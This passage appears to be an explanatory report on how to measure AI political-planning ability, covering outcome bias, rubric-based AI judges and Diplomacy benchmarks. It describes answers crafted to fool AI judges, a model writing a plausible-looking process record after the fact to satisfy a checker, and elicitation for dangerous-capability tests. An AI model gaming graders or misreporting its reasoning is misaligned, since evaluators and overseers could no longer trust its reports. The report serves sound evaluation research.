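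A small study could detect the difference if an AI system were overwhelmingly better at politics than the people it advised. According to the MRC CBU table, detecting a rise from 50 to 90 per cent takes only 21 contests per arm. For smaller effects, Hickey and colleagues, writing for surgeons, suggest that researchers who cannot find enough patients might pool cases from several centres or choose an outcome that occurs more often. A study of council campaigns could likewise combine many towns, or count how many undecided members came round instead of recording only a win or a loss. But pooling brings in contests that differ more from one another, and counting members adds less information than it seems to because their votes are not all independent. On the residents' council, for example, one member usually votes with another.

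### The same plan in different hands

Suppose a plan begins with a private conversation about the budget with the member who worries about the cost. A former mayor could arrange it in a day, but a newcomer to the town might wait six weeks and then get ten minutes with an assistant. The same plan may therefore be excellent for the mayor and poor for the newcomer.

CSIS describes this dependence using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which an outcome becomes feasible for an actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, authority, personnel and a distribution network. AI can add missing rungs, but actors start with different rungs already in place. For propaganda, the audience is a rung that the model does not supply, so the same text could have a large effect if it comes from a party with a million followers and almost none if it comes from a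 person with forty.

The CSIS guide also cites findings from biology that raise doubts about judging plans on paper, because better documents may not lead directly to better results. In one study, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed work with several stages. The two studies also differ in other ways, and political plans don't require laboratory work, so the comparison is limited.

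Shevlane and colleagues' proposals for testing models leave out what they call structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces. They argue that tests of a model reveal less about these risks because so much depends on factors outside it. They do include political strategy in their list of capabilities, which is reasonable, since how well a model understands a council doesn't depend on who is asking. But whether that understanding leads to influence depends on many of the same outside factors.

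CSIS recommends tests for specific actors, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. A written test can do part of this by stating who is asking, how much money they have and who will return their calls. It could then give a model the same bus-lane problem twice, once for the former mayor and once for the newcomer. If the two plans were the same, the model would have overlooked important differences between the two people, and a grader could see this without waiting for a vote.

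### Judging the result or the reasoning

A grader can judge a plan by whether it succeeds or by whether it was sensible given what the planner knew at the time. Decision researchers generally prefer the second approach for a single decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. For example, the residents would still have chosen well if they picked a plan with a 60 per cent chance of success over one with a 50 per cent chance and then lost.

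People find this hard to accept in practice. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. This tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result adds no relevant information, is called outcome bias.

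The original experiment had only twenty students, and each of them saw both versions of the story. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online, showed each person only one version, and registered their methods in advance. The bias was larger, at between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among people who said that the outcome should not count. Neither study used political plans, but nothing in the findings suggests that graders who know who won a vote would avoid the bias. As a precaution, graders can score a plan before the result is known or without being told the result.

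Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is still some evidence of a bad decision when the planner knew things that the judge does not. Such private knowledge is common in politics. A councillor may have told the residents in confidence what would change her vote, and a grader who has only the document cannot know whether the plan made good use of it. Judges can also learn from results over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually shows how many are red.

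Judging a plan by its reasoning also has a serious weakness in politics. The students in the heart experiment knew that 8 per cent of patients died, but nobody can look up the share of councillors who change their minds after a conversation about parking. Graders have to estimate such probabilities themselves, so a plan can look well reasoned because it relies on the same wrong estimates. Even if judging reasoning is better in principle than judging results, experiments are needed to find out how accurate expert graders are.

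### How other fields judge uncertain plans

Doctors, military staffs and investors also plan under uncertainty, and nobody concludes that they cannot tell good plans from bad. That is some reason to think political plans can be judged too, but each of those fields can draw on something that a residents' group lacks.

Medicine has large numbers of similar cases. Hickey and colleagues describe a trial that compared two forms of heart bypass surgery, one using a single chest artery and the other using two. The investigators expected 25 per cent of patients in one group and 20 per cent in the other to die within ten years. They calculated that they needed 1,464 patients per arm for a power of 90 per cent, and they eventually enrolled 3,102. Thousands of people need much the same operation, and nobody disputes that survival is better than death. Even so, 16.4 per cent of the patients assigned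 to the two-artery operation did not get it, and campaigners would probably depart from an assigned plan more often than surgeons do. (Trials with real people can still answer narrower political questions.)

Doctors are also prone to outcome bias in individual cases, even though they have clinical trials to draw on. According to Science-Based Medicine's *outcome bias in clinical decision making and the assessment of our peers*, a bad result can lead them to judge their own and their colleagues' decisions more harshly and make them less likely to recommend appropriate tests or treatments later.

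Investors get frequent results in a common unit, money, and can compare a fund with a market index, which roughly substitutes for knowing what would have happened otherwise. Luck still misleads them. Outcome bias is especially pronounced where luck plays a large part, according to a paper from NewEdge Wealth, an investment firm. A town council has no such index, and it votes far less often than prices change.

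Military staff work is closer to politics, because the enemy reacts and nobody can fight the same battle twice. Staffs usually compare several courses of action, check whether the available forces could carry them out, and play through the enemy's likely responses. This doesn't give them a reliable probability of victory, but it does expose a plan that needs more fuel than the army has or works only if the enemy stays still. The residents could check their own plan similarly by counting the votes, confirming that the engineers will approve the design, and asking what the shopkeepers will do.

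Charitable foundations that pay for advocacy face the problem most directly, since they must choose between political plans before they know the results. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Teles and Schmitt argued that the link between advocacy and its results is elusive and often indirect. They concluded that evaluating advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" and not a scientific method, as quoted in a later article in the same publication. *Assessing Advocacy*, also published there, takes a more hopeful view. It proposes that funders check each project for nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing, and use the findings alongside expert judgement.

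The two positions are closer than they seem, because both rely on informed people to look for a plan's strengths and faults. A checklist can help these people agree that a plan with only three votes is not ready. It helps much less in choosing between two sound plans, such as the quiet talks and the public campaign, when the better choice depends on how angry the shopkeepers will be.

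## Can experts or AI judges grade a written plan?

A political plan has no answer key, and a single vote shows little about how good the plan was. Most tests of open-ended planning therefore use a human expert or an AI judge to grade the plan, which can be done long before a council votes. It is harder to find out how accurately the grade reflects the plan's quality.

### From a single score to a rubric

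The simplest method is to ask experts to score the plan. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), four or five researchers in the field rated each project from 1 to 10 for qualities such as novelty and effectiveness. The residents who want a bus lane could send their plan to five former councillors and average the scores. But one councillor may give a 6 to a plan that another would give an 8, and a score alone doesn't show the residents what the plan lacks.

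Pairwise comparison gets around the difference in scales. A judge reads two plans and picks the better one, and researchers combine many such choices into a ranking. A common way to combine them, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each plan *i* a strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that plan *i* beats plan *j* with probability:

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

When two equally strong plans are compared, each wins half the time, and a plan that scores 1.1 higher than another wins about three quarters of the time. Comparing every plan with every other takes a lot of reading, since 60 plans form 1,770 pairs. The comparisons also only rank the plans, so a plan can come first even if all 60 are hopeless.

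A rubric splits the judgement into parts. For each criterion *i*, the judge decides whether the plan meets it (*x<sub>i</sub>* = 1) or not (*x<sub>i</sub>* = 0). The rubric's author has already given each criterion a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the plan meets:

*S* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

The bus-lane rubric from earlier gives three points for noticing the two linked votes and one for a sensible timetable. Suppose it also gives two points for checking that the engineers will approve the design and two for preparing for the shopkeepers' petition. A plan that misses only the linked votes scores 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. From the points for each criterion, the residents can see what to fix, and two judges who disagree can find where their scores differ.

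An AI judge receives the plan and the rubric and answers yes or no to each criterion, usually with a short reason. In one of the benchmarks below, grading a plan cost between 1 and 17 US cents, depending on the judge.

### Idea2Plan and XpertBench

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models turn a research idea into a research plan. They used 200 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2025, excluding any that were public before the newest model's training data ended, so that no model could recall the answer from its training data. A language model, o4-mini, extracted the idea and the plan from each paper, then turned the plan into a list of yes/no questions.

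One of the papers examines whether tricks that get past a model's refusals also make its answers worse. Two of the rubric's criteria are whether a plan defines a measure of how useful the answers remain and whether it examines how the difficulty of the questions affects the loss of usefulness. GPT-5's plan met the first but not the second. The criteria allow for different approaches, so a plan can cite a similar paper or choose a comparable data set and still meet them.

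The score is the share of yes answers in each of five sections, averaged over the sections and then over the papers. GPT-5 scored 62.0 per cent with a one-line prompt. On a newer set of 100 papers from 2026, GPT-5.5 also scored 62.0 per cent by itself, and 75.1 per cent when it worked as an agent that could search the scientific literature. (The two sets contain different papers, so the equal scores do not mean that GPT-5.5 is no better than GPT-5.)

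Huang and colleagues also estimated the highest possible score by giving a model the original paper and asking it to write the plan. It scored 85.8 per cent overall on the 2026 papers but only 51.7 per cent on resources and ethics, well below the 70.0 per cent that GPT-5.5 scored with its search tool. The plans did poorly in that section even though they were drawn from studies that researchers had successfully carried out, perhaps because papers often leave out practical details such as computing time. A rubric measures what a document mentions, and people can do good work without mentioning everything in the rubric.

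*XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, uses rubrics to grade professional work. Practitioners in finance, law, education, medicine and other fields supplied its 1,346 tasks from their own jobs. An AI model drafted each rubric, an expert rewrote it and at least one other expert reviewed it. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria. The experts gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10 and labelled it essential, important or optional.

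For each task, the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also received another model's answer as a worked example, with experts' marks and their reasons for them. On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 66.2 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 64.8 per cent.

Both benchmarks show that rubrics can cover far more than stored answers can, but neither covers politics. XpertBench includes only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excludes those that depend on subjective preference. This makes the grades more reliable, but it would also exclude the question of whether the residents should settle for a shorter bus lane. Idea2Plan can draw its criteria from a published paper because the research has already been done. A winning campaign could supply criteria in the same way, but nobody would know which of its steps had helped it win.

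### High scores for plans that will probably fail

When a score is the weighted share of criteria met, an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. XpertBench publishes a sample rubric for comparing two defence companies, with seven essential criteria worth 10 points each and five important ones worth 7 each, for a total of 105. An answer that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others still scores 95 out of 105, or 90 per cent, because essential criteria differ from important ones only in being worth three more points.

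This matters little when the parts of an answer are separate, as they largely are in a company report. It matters a great deal in a plan whose steps all have to succeed. Suppose the residents must get the engineers' approval, get the lane onto the agenda, settle the budget question, keep their two supporters and defeat a motion to put off the vote. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is:

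0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A judge who rates the steps one at a time and averages the ratings would report 80 per cent for a plan that fails two times out of three. The average can even put plans in the wrong order, as these invented cases show:

| Plan | Chance of each necessary step | Average | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fairly safe steps | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 33% |
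| Four very safe steps and a long shot | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Two riskier steps | 70%, 70% | 70% | 49% |

The two-step plan has the lowest average and the best chance of winning. Adding detail to a plan can make this mismatch worse, because each new safe step raises the average while the chance of success stays the same or falls.

A rubric can also score a plan too low by giving too little credit for a fallback. If the five-step plan includes a six-month trial as a fallback, and the trial has a 40 per cent chance of passing when the main proposal fails, the chance of getting some kind of bus lane rises from 33 to about 60 per cent. A rubric might give that fallback only one point out of twenty.

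A rubric can also count one thing several times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a doctor who treats two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence, although both will be high for the same reason. If a rubric asks whether the plan has a budget, whether it names a source of money and whether it answers the member who worries about the cost, one good paragraph about money may satisfy all three.

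### Judges can agree and still be wrong

Researchers usually check a grading method by testing whether different judges give the same marks. Huang and colleagues had two people independently apply the rubrics to 30 plans. The two agreed on 88.4 per cent of the questions, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance, and a third person settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared AI judges' marks with the final human marks. GPT-5 came closest, and o4-mini, which they used for most of their grading, matched the human marks on about 90 per cent of questions.

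XpertBench compared its AI judge's preferences between answers with those of human experts, and reports a score of 52.0 per cent for agreement minus disagreement. If every case was either an agreement or a disagreement, the judge and the experts preferred the same answer in 76 per cent of cases and opposite answers in 24 per cent. The top two models on the benchmark scored less than two points apart, so their order is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

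These figures show that people and models can apply a rubric fairly consistently. Nobody carried out the plans, so the figures are not evidence that plans with more yes answers would have led to better research.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problem as "agreement is not validity". In its example, a customer asks about returning an electronic device, and a fluent reply promises 60 days when the shop's policy allows 30. If the rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, several judges may all give the reply a high mark.

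The researchers, who work at Amazon, measured how often this can happen. For each criterion in a rubric, one model wrote an answer meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. An AI judge scored the answer. Another model, which saw neither the score nor the method of attack, then decided whether the answer did defeat the purpose. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that the judge scored highly and the other model found to defeat the purpose.

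Roy and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to close the loopholes, and the share of attacks that worked fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Someone who monitored only agreement would have missed the improvement, or thought the rubric had become slightly worse. The tests used ordinary chatbot conversations, and a model made the final decision, so the exact rates may not carry over to political plans.

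If a criterion requires a political plan to anticipate opponents' replies, a plan could list ten possible objections from shopkeepers and answer each with a promise to listen respectfully. That plan would meet the criterion as worded but would be useless against a motion to postpone the vote.

Older research on business plans shows the same gap between agreement and accuracy. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports that Csaszar and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's scores for startup strategies and those of expert judges. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with whether a company succeeds. If the AI's scores are related to success only through what they share with the experts' scores, their correlation with success is 0.52 × 0.3, or about 0.16.

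An AI judge might notice things that the experts miss, and so grade plans better than they do. Comparing its scores with theirs could not show this, because every disagreement would count as the AI judge's mistake.

### What AI judges get wrong

AI judges tend to be lenient. All five that Huang and colleagues tested wrongly marked criteria as met more often than they wrongly marked them as unmet, despite instructions to read strictly. About one in seven of o4-mini's yes answers was wrong, as were more than a quarter of GPT-5-mini's. Leniency probably helps vague plans most, because they leave more room for a generous reading. That would make comparisons between plans unfair, whereas raising every plan's score equally would do little harm.

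Length also raises scores. When Huang and colleagues let models write more, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced longer plans that met more of the criteria. GPT-5 still came first when the researchers limited the length, so length did not fully explain its lead. The rubric is partly at fault, since a human judge using it would also tick more criteria for a longer document. But for a residents' group with six volunteers, a plan with 30 actions may be worse than one with five.

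The wording of the rubric can harm grading more than the choice of judge. Shen and colleagues, at Meta, had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers in 350 difficult pairs, mostly about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. With no rubric, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time. When it first wrote itself a rubric from the question alone, accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent. Showing it sample answers before it wrote the rubric raised accuracy to 66.8 per cent, and repeatedly splitting broad criteria, discarding bad ones and reweighting the rest raised it to 73.3 per cent. Newer judges will start out more accurate than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the 30-point spread came from the rubrics alone.

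The researchers dropped any criterion that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This works in fields where people know which model is stronger, but nobody has established that for politics, so the filter might keep criteria that reward whatever the more expensive model tends to write.

AI judges may also favour writing like their own, a risk that XpertBench calls "self-enhancement bias". In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the 14 models tested, and it gave itself the lowest score, 38.2 per cent. This is a small piece of evidence against a large bias, but people would have to grade the same answers to rule out a subtler one. In Idea2Plan, o4-mini wrote the rubrics and graded the plans. It was also one of the models tested, and it scored well below GPT-5.

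Mistakes shared by the planner and the judge are a more serious worry than favouritism. Romasanta and colleagues found that leading models prefer fashionable advice, and a judge with the same preference would reward it every time. If the planner and the judge both assume that councillors respond to public pressure, both will miss that the member who worries about the cost resents that pressure.

AI judges may undervalue unusual plans in particular. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which AI reviews of scientific papers focused too much on technical soundness and less on novelty than expert reviews did. It also cites a finding that the quality of AI judges varies a good deal from task to task, so each new use needs its own check against human marks. Good results on research plans are therefore not enough reason to trust a judge on political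 ones.

### Do good grades predict good results?

Si and colleagues ran the most direct test, in a field where people can carry out a plan in weeks. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas written by other experts or by an AI system, and the AI ideas scored higher. The researchers then recruited 43 people with research experience and randomly assigned each person one idea to carry out, 19 written by experts and 24 by the AI system. Participants had three months and could adjust details of the experiments, but not the central method. They worked for about 100 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which reviewers graded without knowing where the idea came from.

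| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They finished lower, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. An idea's scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting.

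The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they had only the idea, many assumed the method would work, and one remarked that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, they looked at whether the method beat simple alternatives, how much it cost and whether the experiment was sound. Some AI ideas also proved impossible to carry out as proposed. Six of them called for studies with human participants, which the people running the projects replaced with automatic scoring, though the gap remained when the researchers left those six out.

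The result calls for caution because the ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, a narrow subject, and people spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, against 113). Different reviewers graded the ideas before and after they were tried, which could have shifted all the scores but would not explain why the AI ideas fell further. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop doesn't show how good current models' ideas are. It is still good evidence about the graders, because human experts judging work in their own field overrated the AI ideas by almost two points out of ten before the ideas were tried.

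The closest evidence from politics is about judging messages. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political practitioners and members of the public which of 172 messages written by practitioners persuade people best. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public. Kalla concluded that practitioners have "fairly poor intuitions about which messages people will find persuasive".

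A grader therefore has little basis for relying on professional instinct to decide whether a leaflet will win over the shopkeepers. But choosing words for a mass audience is only one part of political work. Broockman and colleagues did not test whether practitioners can count votes, spot who controls an agenda or tell which councillor will follow another. Practitioners may well judge these things better than they judge a leaflet's effect, because they get quicker and clearer feedback on them.

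Experts can sometimes predict the effects of messages. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Americans' attitudes to masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts had some relation to the results, but all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. If graders of political plans share that optimism, they may rank plans reasonably well and still overestimate every plan's chance of success.

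Asking the audience for its opinion does not solve the problem either. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but making a message more likeable does not necessarily make it more persuasive. Many campaigns prefer to test their messages in experiments. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns can test advertisements this way, but they can't show seven councillors several versions of the same negotiation.

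Business research gives little reason to trust such grades. Allen and McDonald report that in the study by Csaszar and colleagues, evaluators preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 over the human versions by 0.14 standard deviations. The difference is small and concerns how the plans read. Allen and McDonald note that most such studies use narrow, one-off tasks without the uncertainty, competitors and delayed feedback that make strategy difficult.

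The evidence supports using grades to find obvious faults, but gives much less support for using them to predict which plans will win. The study of research ideas deserves the most weight because it randomly assigned the ideas and measured what happened to them. Political success is probably harder to predict than research success, because opponents can organise against a political plan.

### Better ways to grade

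One remedy is to average the verdicts of many judges. Allen and McDonald describe a 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues in which groups of language models compared 60 startup business models in pairs. Individual verdicts were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined ranking resembled that of human strategy experts. A second experiment with 60 real plans from a university competition gave similar results.

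How much averaging helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If *k* judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of this many fully independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. Ten runs of the same model probably make very similar errors, so a panel gains more from one former councillor than from another ten runs. Averaging also leaves any shared bias untouched. If every judge is too optimistic, so is the average. (The same formula applies to overlapping criteria in a rubric, which is why Shen and colleagues reduce the weight of criteria that tend to rise and fall together.)

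A rubric can also cap the score of any plan that fails an essential criterion, say at 40 per cent, however good the rest is. Roy and colleagues include such caps among their repairs, along with rules that stop strength on one point from making up for failure on another. A plan that can win only three of the four votes it needs would then fail.

Caps increase the effect of the judge's errors on the score. In tests by Huang and colleagues, when a plan met a criterion, o4-mini recognised this about 92 per cent of the time. If a rubric has seven essential criteria and the errors are independent, a plan that meets all seven will get full credit for them only about 56 per cent of the time (0.92<sup>7</sup>). Caps are therefore best suited to a few facts that a judge can check with near certainty, such as the number of votes required.

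Graders could also estimate the chance that each step succeeds and multiply the results. This accounts for the plan's need for every step to work, but errors in the estimates compound. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of success and a grader estimates 90, the grader will give the plan a 59 per cent chance instead of 33. Graders could realistically make this mistake, since the forecasters in the mask study consistently overestimated effects.

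In adversarial critique, a human or AI critic looks for a step that would make the plan fail, and the planner or a second AI system replies. In a debate, the two sides continue until a judge decides. This gives the judge a narrower question than whether the whole plan is good. Anyone can check a claim that the plan never obtains the engineers' approval. But if the critic claims that quiet talks will leak and anger the shopkeepers, the judge still has to guess, and may side with whoever argues better. Critique should therefore be good at exposing plans that cannot work, but much weaker at choosing between plans that might work.

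Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* (2026) proposes judging whether the planner followed the sort of process that tends to produce good plans: breaking the goal into parts, naming the uncertainties, deciding which of them are worth resolving, and imagining failures in advance. A poor process can still produce a promising document, and Elicit expects that models will soon write plans that look quite good to people whether or not they are. The company suggests tools that check whether a model considered all the relevant evidence, and others that test a plan against many simulated futures to find conditions in which it fails.

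Elicit sells planning tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its post includes images from an internal test version but no results showing that plans from better processes succeed more often. The argument is still consistent with Baron and Hershey's case for judging a decision by the reasoning behind it instead of its result.

Checking the process also catches some things that a rubric for the finished plan would miss. For example, two plans may both recommend settling the budget question first, one because the planner worked out which council members follow which others, and the other because budgets usually come first. Only the first planner would change the order if the voting alliances changed.

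But to see that difference, a checker needs a trustworthy record of the work, including the options the planner rejected. A model that can predict what the checker wants can choose a plan first and write a careful-looking account afterward. The checker could instead change a fact, such as by giving the second vote to the member who worries about parking, and see whether the plan changes in the right way.

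## What do strategy and negotiation games show?

When an AI can play out its plan against opponents, researchers can judge the plan by the game's outcome instead of relying on a grader. The rules set the goal in advance, which removes most of the disagreement about what counts as success. Opponents respond to each move, and researchers can replay the same position hundreds of times to average out luck, which they can't do with a real council's vote on a bus lane. But games make plans easier to judge because they are simpler than real politics, so a high score may reflect skill at the game rather than at politics.

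### Diplomacy and the value of talk

Diplomacy is probably the board game closest to coalition politics. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for 34 "supply centres", and the first to control 18 wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. Their promises aren't binding. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place normally fails without support, and a player who gets no help from others rarely gains much territory.

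In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy, a board game famous for negotiation, at a human level. Cicero combined a language model, tiny by current standards, with a separate planning program, and had learned from records of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy on the board and much less through its communication. A system can therefore play Diplomacy well without being an especially good negotiator.

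Games between people also suggest that messages only partly explain who wins. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used an AI judge to label players' messages for eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and discussing particular moves. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24. Even the strongest, for discussing moves, accounts for less than 6 per cent of the variation in gains (0.24² ≈ 0.058). The tactics may not have caused the gains, because a player who is already winning may have more allies to write to.

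Counting tactics gives weaker evidence than the analysis of Cicero because it doesn't measure how well players used them. One well-timed message can decide a game, but it counts the same as a routine compliment. Still, a Diplomacy result reflects at least two abilities, and only one of them resembles persuading a councillor.

### Twenty games as France

Earlier Diplomacy systems needed special training, but Duffy and colleagues wrote software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game, including negotiation. Each turn, the model receives a written description of the board, a list of legal moves, its current relationships with the other players and its private diary. It exchanges messages in three rounds of talks and then gives its orders.

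The tested model always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Each tested model plays 20 games, which start in 1901 and run until 1925 at the latest. Keeping the country and opponents the same reduces the effect of luck and makes the models easier to compare.

A bare count of wins would waste information, because a France that almost won would count the same as one that was wiped out in a few years. Duffy and colleagues therefore use this Game Score:

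Game Score = *Y*<sub>alive</sub> + *SC* + *W* × (*Y*<sub>max</sub> − *Y*<sub>win</sub>)

*Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year in which the other players eliminate France, or the final year if they never do. *SC* is the number of supply centres France holds at that point. *W* is 1 if France wins and 0 if it does not, so the last part is a bonus for winning early. The paper does not state how it counts years, but the models' average scores lie between 29 and 41, which fits only if 1925 counts as about 25. These invented cases count years from 1900:

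| France's result | Years | Centres | Bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
| Survives to 1925 with 8 centres | 25 | 8 | 0 | 33 |
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 40.6. The weakest model in the published results, Gemma-3-12b, averaged 29.4, barely above the 28 that France would score by just keeping its three original centres until 1925.

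The score gives substantial credit for coming close to winning. A France with 17 centres in 1925 has not won but scores 42, only one point less than a France that takes its eighteenth centre that year. This is sensible for comparing models, since it separates a near miss from a heavy defeat. In politics, though, a near miss is often worth less. The residents who want a bus lane need four votes out of seven, and they get no lane if they win only three.

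The averages followed the models' general ability to some extent. Across the twelve models in the results, the Game Score had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that their test ranks models sensibly, but it could also mean that the test partly measures general competence. The correlation leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained. Some of the remaining variation comes from luck and some from skill with the game's notation. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and a model can lose centres that way without having misjudged another player.

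### Negotiation can lower a score

o3 and Kimi-K2 got similar results in different ways. o3 stayed on fairly good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations might actually hold o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its friends. To find out, they had both models play the same games with no messages at all.

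| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With negotiation | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without negotiation | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The model o3 was probably better without negotiation, but with negotiation the gap was far too small to distinguish from chance.

The figures do not establish that negotiation reduced o3's lead. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the lead without negotiation and 2.4 points for the lead with it. The two leads differ by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 (√(1.3² + 2.4²)), so it could easily be due to chance. In games with negotiation, reliably detecting even a three-point gap would take about 100 games per model instead of 20. That is affordable for small models, which cost about $15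 to test on 20 games, but less so for o3, which cost $250.

An earlier test found a similar pattern in an older model. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on classical planning problems, board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy. In Diplomacy with four AI players, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, finished with 17 supply centres when players could not talk and 10 when they could, and the number of regions it controlled fell from 37 to 18. The related model o1-preview fell from 15 centres to 11, but GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16.

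Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well. Another explanation that fits their figures is that o1 befriended other players and stopped conquering them, as Duffy and colleagues suspected of o3. When it could negotiate, o1 gave fewer orders of every kind, but a larger share of its moves succeeded (85 per cent, up from 70), as did a larger share of its attacks (83 per cent, up from 44). A confused player would more likely have made worse moves. o1 was also the most peaceful negotiator by far, with about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and other players accepted its proposals more often than anyone else's.

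If so, the low score reflects what the rules reward. Diplomacy has one winner, so a lasting peace that suits several players counts as a failure for all of them. Many political goals don't require the other side to lose. The residents, for example, would be delighted with an agreement that the shopkeepers could also accept. Welfare Diplomacy, the variant that TakeOverBench considered and rejected, is meant to correct for this by having players balance conquest against the welfare of their own people. Even in a game with clear rules, somebody has to decide what counts as doing well, and a model's rank can depend on that decision.

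### What a better prompt can do

Small models play Diplomacy passively. Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9 per cent of the time, and a unit that holds captures nothing. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to encourage attack. The first version ranked the model's priorities, with support for its own attacks at the top. The second stressed that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend. The third told the model that holding never wins and required it to list the centres it would capture. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 24.1 per cent.

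The effect on results was just as large. Playing France, the same model, Devstral-Small, won 3 out of 10 games with the original instructions and 9 out of 10 with the third version. Ten games is a small sample, but if the instructions had made no difference, a gap this wide in either direction would appear only about once in fifty times.

So a single score can badly understate what a model can do. Anyone who ran only the original prompt would have concluded that Devstral-Small was a mediocre player, but a determined user would try other prompts. A test of dangerous capabilities therefore has to include a serious attempt to elicit the model's best performance.

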